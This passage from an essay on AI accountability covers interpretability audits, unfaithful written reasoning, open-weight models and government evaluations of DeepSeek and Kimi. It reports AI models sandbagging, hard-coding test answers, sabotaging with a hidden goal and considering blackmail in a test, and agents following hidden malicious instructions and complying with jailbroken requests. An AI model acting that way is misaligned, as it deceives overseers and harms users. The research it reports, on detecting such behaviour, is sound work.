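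When explanations make people trust a model more, their decisions can become more accurate overall even as they catch fewer of its errors. Suppose a screening model makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right, and a recruiter accepts 70% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones. If she reverses the rest, she makes 62 correct decisions and catches six of the model's 20 errors. Now the software adds explanations, and she accepts 85% of both kinds. Her correct decisions rise to 71, but she catches only three errors. A vendor could truthfully advertise the improvement in accuracy, but if the model wrongly rejected the nurse, the recruiter is now half as likely to reverse that decision.

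Experts have trouble with explanations too. In the sandbagging game, the probes correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models, but they also gave false alarms, and the blue team had no good way to tell which flags were right. AI auditors sometimes had the right evidence and didn't use it. One of Sheshadri and colleagues' models cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder picked out features about the format of programming problems, but the auditors kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

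Summaries can also lose evidence. Treutlein and colleagues' automated auditor flagged sabotage in individual transcripts, but its overall reports exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The human auditor caught the other two by reading the worst transcripts himself. A system card is a similar summary, and outside readers can't check the transcripts behind it.

### Reasoning that models write down

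Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives anyone who can see it a partial view of how they reached the answer. This text is much easier to read than activations, but it is an output of the model, and the computation that determined the answer may not appear in it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Similarly, a hiring model could write that a candidate "lacks recent experience" when her age had changed the score.

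The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing.

A model's written reasoning is still worth reading. One of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal to sabotage Anthropic. In a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer, the written reasoning showed that Claude suspected a test more often than the descriptions of activations did, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had sampled only fifty points in responses thousands of words long. An incriminating passage is good evidence of a problem, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that there is no problem. A developer that publishes only reasoning without such passages therefore tells outsiders very little.

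### Who can repeat the analysis

The laws in California, New York and the EU don't require developers to publish what they find inside their models, so researchers can't compare outcomes before and after a requirement, as they could with drinking water. A law requiring this would be hard to write today because interpretability has no agreed unit to report. Cammarata's 90%, for example, would change with the definition of a single job. The methods also change quickly. A law passed in 2024 might well have required reports from sparse autoencoders, which gave Sheshadri and colleagues' agents little help overall.

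As with the CV studies, outsiders can repeat this work freely only on open models. Tigges and colleagues published their neuron results on 10 November 2026, and by 28 November inneratom-ai had run part of the analysis on 23 models and qualified the conclusion. Anthropic released its code and trained versions for several open models, so outsiders can test its method, but only Anthropic can check its findings about Claude Opus 4.6. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) similarly complains that outsiders can't check the neuron findings on closed models, but expects at least some of them to carry over.

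The computation needed to read activations in English narrows the group further. A developer has to train two copies of the model and then generate hundreds of words or word fragments for each activation. Anthropic says this makes it impractical to read every point in a long transcript.

Somebody therefore has to choose which points to read, and the choice can determine the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a response as showing test recognition if any of fifty sampled points did, and they acknowledge that this rule is arbitrary. If each point independently has a 0.6% chance of showing it, a developer will report 6% when sampling ten points per response, 26% when sampling fifty and 70% when sampling 200, all for the same model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues soundly recommend using the figure only to compare tests or conditions, but a reader who sees a single percentage in a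 system card has nothing to compare it with.

Developers can also choose which explanations to publish. A long response might yield 2,000 descriptions, some of them false, and a company could include only the five most reassuring in its report. Marquis and colleagues measured this kind of selective disclosure in companies' environmental reports. Campaigners could look for emissions that a polluter had left out, but they have no way to check for omitted activations.

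The problem is most serious after an incident. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) includes investigating misbehaviour and explaining its causes to the public among the tasks of Anthropic's interpretability team. The people with the best tools for finding out why a model broke into somebody's computer therefore work for the company that may be liable for it. They may investigate honestly, as Anthropic's unflattering account of its own break-ins suggests, but the company still chooses its investigators, just as factories in Gujarat chose who measured their chimney emissions. A regulator could require the developer to preserve the exact version of the model involved and the records of what it did. An outside team could then choose which points in the transcript to examine and rerun the analysis on the developer's computers, without taking a copy of the weights.

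## What open weights have let outsiders check

Only Anthropic can check its findings about Claude's internals, but anyone can examine a model with published weights. Researchers used downloaded models for the CV studies and most of the neuron experiments. Government evaluators now use them too, and have tested some of developers' claims about their own products.

### What comes with the download

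The Beijing company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face. Anyone who downloads the parameters can run and modify the model without using the developer's app or paid interface, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* explains.

Researchers can also keep testing the same version of a downloaded model, whereas a company can change a hosted model overnight. In Interconnects' *Transparency and (shifting) priority stacks*, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) criticises OpenAI for updating its GPT-4o model with hardly any documentation. A researcher who had measured ChatGPT's hiring bias the week before the update could not have returned to the old version to check whether a new result came from the update or from her own test.

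Testers who run a model themselves can keep their questions secret from the developer, which might otherwise train on them. They can bypass any filter that the developer runs alongside the model. They can also retrain the model to find out what a skilled user could get it to do. In the sandbagging game, the ability to retrain was the most useful kind of access.

The weights contain no readable record of training, such as a list of the training documents. They also don't show which safety tests the developer ran, who approved the release or what customers do with the model.

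Large models are also expensive to examine. If each parameter takes up one byte, K3.1 Pro needs about 2.8 terabytes of memory just to load, or roughly twenty of Nvidia's H200 chips. A university can rent that much hardware, but the nurse in the hiring example can't run the model at home to check anything.

### Open weights and fully open releases

USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper on China's AI strategy from a US congressional commission, distinguishes open-weight models, whose developers publish only the parameters, from fully open-source ones, which also include code and training data. Most of the models it calls open are only open-weight. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, is less strict about AI. Its 2024 definition requires detailed information about the training data but not always the data itself.

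Access to the training data allows different checks. Ai2 publishes the training data for its OLMo models, along with a tool that finds passages in the data that match a model's output word for word. If a vendor had built its hiring software on an OLMo model, the nurse could search the data for the CV she once posted online, which she couldn't do with the weights alone.

*Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) compared more than 45 AI systems whose makers described them as open. It found that many were open-weight at best and that providers often withheld information about training data. Some licences also restrict use. Meta called its Llama models open source, but a company with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission to use them.

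When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, it also released a technical report and some of the software it uses to run large models, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). But it had not disclosed the training datasets when it launched K3, as *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* noted.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 pieces of information, gives a rough measure of how much open developers disclose besides their weights. The table uses the 2025 scores, which are approximate for Meta and Mistral.

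| Company | Score | Model scored |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Open weights |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Open weights |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Open weights |
| Meta | 31 | Open weights |
| Alibaba | 26 | Open weights |
| Mistral | 18 | Closed |

The five companies scored on open models averaged about 50, and the eight scored on closed models averaged about 35. The open group's lead comes entirely from IBM and AI21 Labs. The other three, which Wan and colleagues describe as among the most influential open developers, averaged 30. IBM and AI21 Labs sell mainly to businesses, as does Writer, which came second with a closed model, so having business customers may explain the high scores better than openness does.

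Open developers reliably disclose what anyone could read from the model files. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave six companies no points for disclosing basic facts such as a model's size and architecture, and all six were scored on closed models.

### Censorship inside the model

When a chatbot gives a slanted answer to a political question, its users can't tell whether the model produced the slant or the company added it through a filter or hidden instructions. A tester who has the weights can run the model without the filter or the instructions.

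In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tested three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. CAISI ran the weights locally, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that, on politically sensitive questions, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. Because CAISI ran the weights locally, the slant was in the models themselves, and a company that builds a product on one will inherit it unless it retrains the model.

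Test results can also depend on the language used. CAISI later found that another Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English, Spanish and Arabic. An evaluator who tested it only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times more likely than agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their work, and in simulations they sent phishing emails and handed over passwords. These security comparisons are harder to interpret than the censorship result, because most of the American models were closed and may have had protections outside the model. They still matter to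 a hospital that plans to run DeepSeek's weights on its own computers, since it would have to add such protections itself.

### Two months behind or eight

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, and its own test results put the model about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) ran the weights on chips it rented, using the settings DeepSeek recommended. It first reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a public science test, to check that it had set the model up correctly. It then gave the model nine tests it had chosen before seeing any results, and concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

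The table compares V4 Pro with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, one of the models that DeepSeek's figures suggested it matched.

| Test | Questions public? | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 92% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | No | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | No | 60% | 44% |

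DeepSeek may have reported the tests on which its model did best, as Milgrom's salesman would. Its training data may have included questions from public tests, or V4 Pro may be worse at the kinds of task in the private tests. Outsiders can't tell from the weights which explanation is right, because they would need the training data and DeepSeek's unpublished results.

CAISI could have found the gap without the weights, since it gave the same tests to closed American models. But because CAISI ran V4 Pro itself, DeepSeek never saw the private questions and couldn't substitute a better model for the test. The finding is also unusually easy to challenge, because anyone who doubts an American agency's assessment of a Chinese competitor can run the public tests on the same weights.

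Shone and Dunlap could test "unlearning" methods only on open models, because checking whether a model still contains knowledge that its developer tried to remove requires access to its weights.

### Moonshot's hacking test

Moonshot said it had removed cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training before publishing the weights. Its announcement gives unusually specific figures, so it is a good test of how much outsiders can check using the weights.

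*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the model's general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. For the public release, it removed both but kept ordinary coding tasks.

Moonshot then tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to get the program to run code of the attacker's choice. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, while the released version solved 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also reports scores of 33.3% for K3 and 85.7% for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model.

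The cut doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but it may do little to stop an attacker who keeps trying. If all the tasks were equally hard, the released version would succeed on about 42% of single attempts, compared with 54% for the other version. After six attempts, the released version would have solved 96% of the tasks and the other 99%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and the released version may never solve some of them, so the true gap could be wider.

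TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on 5 November that the weights were on Hugging Face. Outsiders can use them to check some, but not all, of Moonshot's claims.

| Moonshot's claim | What outsiders can check with the weights |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro is much better than K3 at exploiting flaws | They can give both models the same tasks |
| It solves 81% of Moonshot's tasks | They need the tasks to check the exact figure, but similar tests could show whether it is plausible |
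| A version without the cuts solved 90.5% | They can't check this without that version |
| Moonshot removed security material from two stages of training | They may find traces of material it missed, but can't confirm the removal |
| The model is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months | They can compare it with those models, if the closed models' safeguards don't refuse the tasks |

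How dangerous the released model is matters most to a security team, and claims about it are among the easiest to test. But outsiders have only Moonshot's word that its precautions reduced the danger, which is the claim that reflects best on the company.

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested K3 on ExploitBench, a university-built test that uses 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% and never ran its own code on the target. The best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. Anyone with enough hardware could give K3.1 Pro the same test and compare its score with K3's. If its score barely rose above 32%, Moonshot's own test would look too easy.

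In that assessment, the two institutes could run only the tests that Moonshot's hosting of K3 allowed, because Moonshot had not yet published the weights. They had to estimate the model's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, so the estimate was much less certain than those for other models.

Researchers would need the weights for a further experiment, in which they retrain K3.1 Pro on a small amount of security material and measure how quickly its score rises. If a few hundred examples brought the score close to 90%, the precaution would offer little protection, because an attacker could do the same.

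### Who is responsible after a download

Lambert, who makes open models for a living, argues that openness lets thousands of academics who can't afford to build a frontier model help study one, and that spreading the knowledge makes it harder for a few companies to concentrate power. Open models also give people an alternative when a company's rules interfere with their work. When Hugging Face was investigating the attack by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on American models obstructed its analysis, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Moonshot argues that open models help organisations find flaws in their own software, especially in old systems that rarely get a security review.

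Attackers can use the same model and remove its safeguards. CAISI noted in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its protections, even ones that resist clever prompts well. The developer of a closed model can withdraw it or block a user if it turns out to be dangerous, but nobody can recall open weights from everyone who has copied them. UK AISI calls the growing hacking ability of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institute had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. Import AI (2026) quotes the institute's warning that defenders have only a short time to prepare.

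Publishing weights also makes outcome reporting harder. A developer that hosts its model can count harmful conversations and investigate complaints. Once a hospital downloads a model, changes it and runs it on its own machines, the developer sees neither the conversations nor the complaints, so it has nothing to report. The nurse would face a worse version of Bovens's problem of many hands, because the developer could truthfully say that it had never heard of the hospital and that somebody had altered its product. A rule that puts reporting duties only on developers would miss such cases, so the hospital would need reporting duties too.

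Evaluators don't always need a public release to get these benefits. As a complement to openness, Lambert supports structured access, which lets approved outsiders study a model in a secure environment. A regulator could use it to run private tests on a fixed version, examine the internals and retrain the model without giving attackers a copy. But a developer that decides who gets access can leave out its harshest critics. The case for public weights is therefore strongest for models that add little to what attackers can already do.

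Moonshot says it doesn't want its open releases to push hacking ability beyond what the most advanced models can already do, according to a Reuters story republished as *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). This principle limits each release relative to other models but sets no fixed limit on how dangerous it can be, so if closed developers keep releasing models that are better at hacking, Moonshot can too.

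### What happened after the findings

CAISI can publish a finding about DeepSeek, but it can't make the company answer questions or pay a fine, so it falls well short of being a forum in Bovens's sense. American politicians did react to the 2025 evaluation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", and Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes the view that it confirmed long-standing warnings about Chinese models.

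It is harder to tell whether DeepSeek or its users changed anything in response. NIST's evaluation reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, but that rise came before the evaluation was published, so it can't show how people responded. CAISI's report on V4 Pro covers ability and cost but not hijacking, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek fixed the weakness.

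Users of open models can fix faults themselves instead of waiting for the developer. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. A customer who finds the same fault in a closed model can only complain or switch. But repairing one copy doesn't hold the developer to account, and everyone else who downloaded the original still has the fault.

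Moonshot's data removal is the best candidate for a case where outside testing changed a developer's conduct. In July the two government institutes reported that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, and three months later Moonshot trained its next model differently. But Moonshot had other reasons to change its training. In mid-October China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware, and the US government was accusing the company of using banned chips. Even with the data removed, the new model is more than twice as successful at hacking as the old one on Moonshot's own test.

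### Whether people read what they can download

Supporters of open-source software often cite "Linus's law", which holds that if enough people look, someone will spot each bug. Research only partly supports it.

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos et al., 2022) estimated that security flaws in large open-source projects went unfixed for about four years on average. The average was about two years in Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, and about seven in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's internet traffic. Heartbleed, a flaw disclosed in 2014, let attackers read passwords and secret keys from servers that used OpenSSL. It had been in the public code for two years. Google pays people to look for flaws in Chromium. OpenSSL had very little money and one full-time developer, and large technology companies began to fund it only after Heartbleed.

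Having more people work on code doesn't necessarily make it safer. *Secure Open Source Collaboration* (Meneely and Williams, 2009) found that in a version of the Linux kernel, files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times more likely to have a security flaw than files changed by fewer. Complicated files probably have both more developers and more flaws, so the extra developers may not have caused the flaws, but they clearly didn't prevent them.

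This evidence suggests that publication works best when checking is somebody's job, as it was for the engineers who repeated auditors' readings in Gujarat. It doesn't show that closed software is safer, since outsiders can't measure how long flaws survive in code they can't see.

Weights are harder to inspect than code. A programmer can read OpenSSL line by line, but checking a model with 2.8 trillion weights means running experiments on expensive hardware. Volunteers run some of these experiments, such as inneratom-ai's neuron study. Large security tests on the biggest models will probably depend on governments and well-funded laboratories, and even they don't cover every release. In early December 2026, a month after Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, NIST's list of publications included evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and two GLM models, but not of K3.1 Pro.
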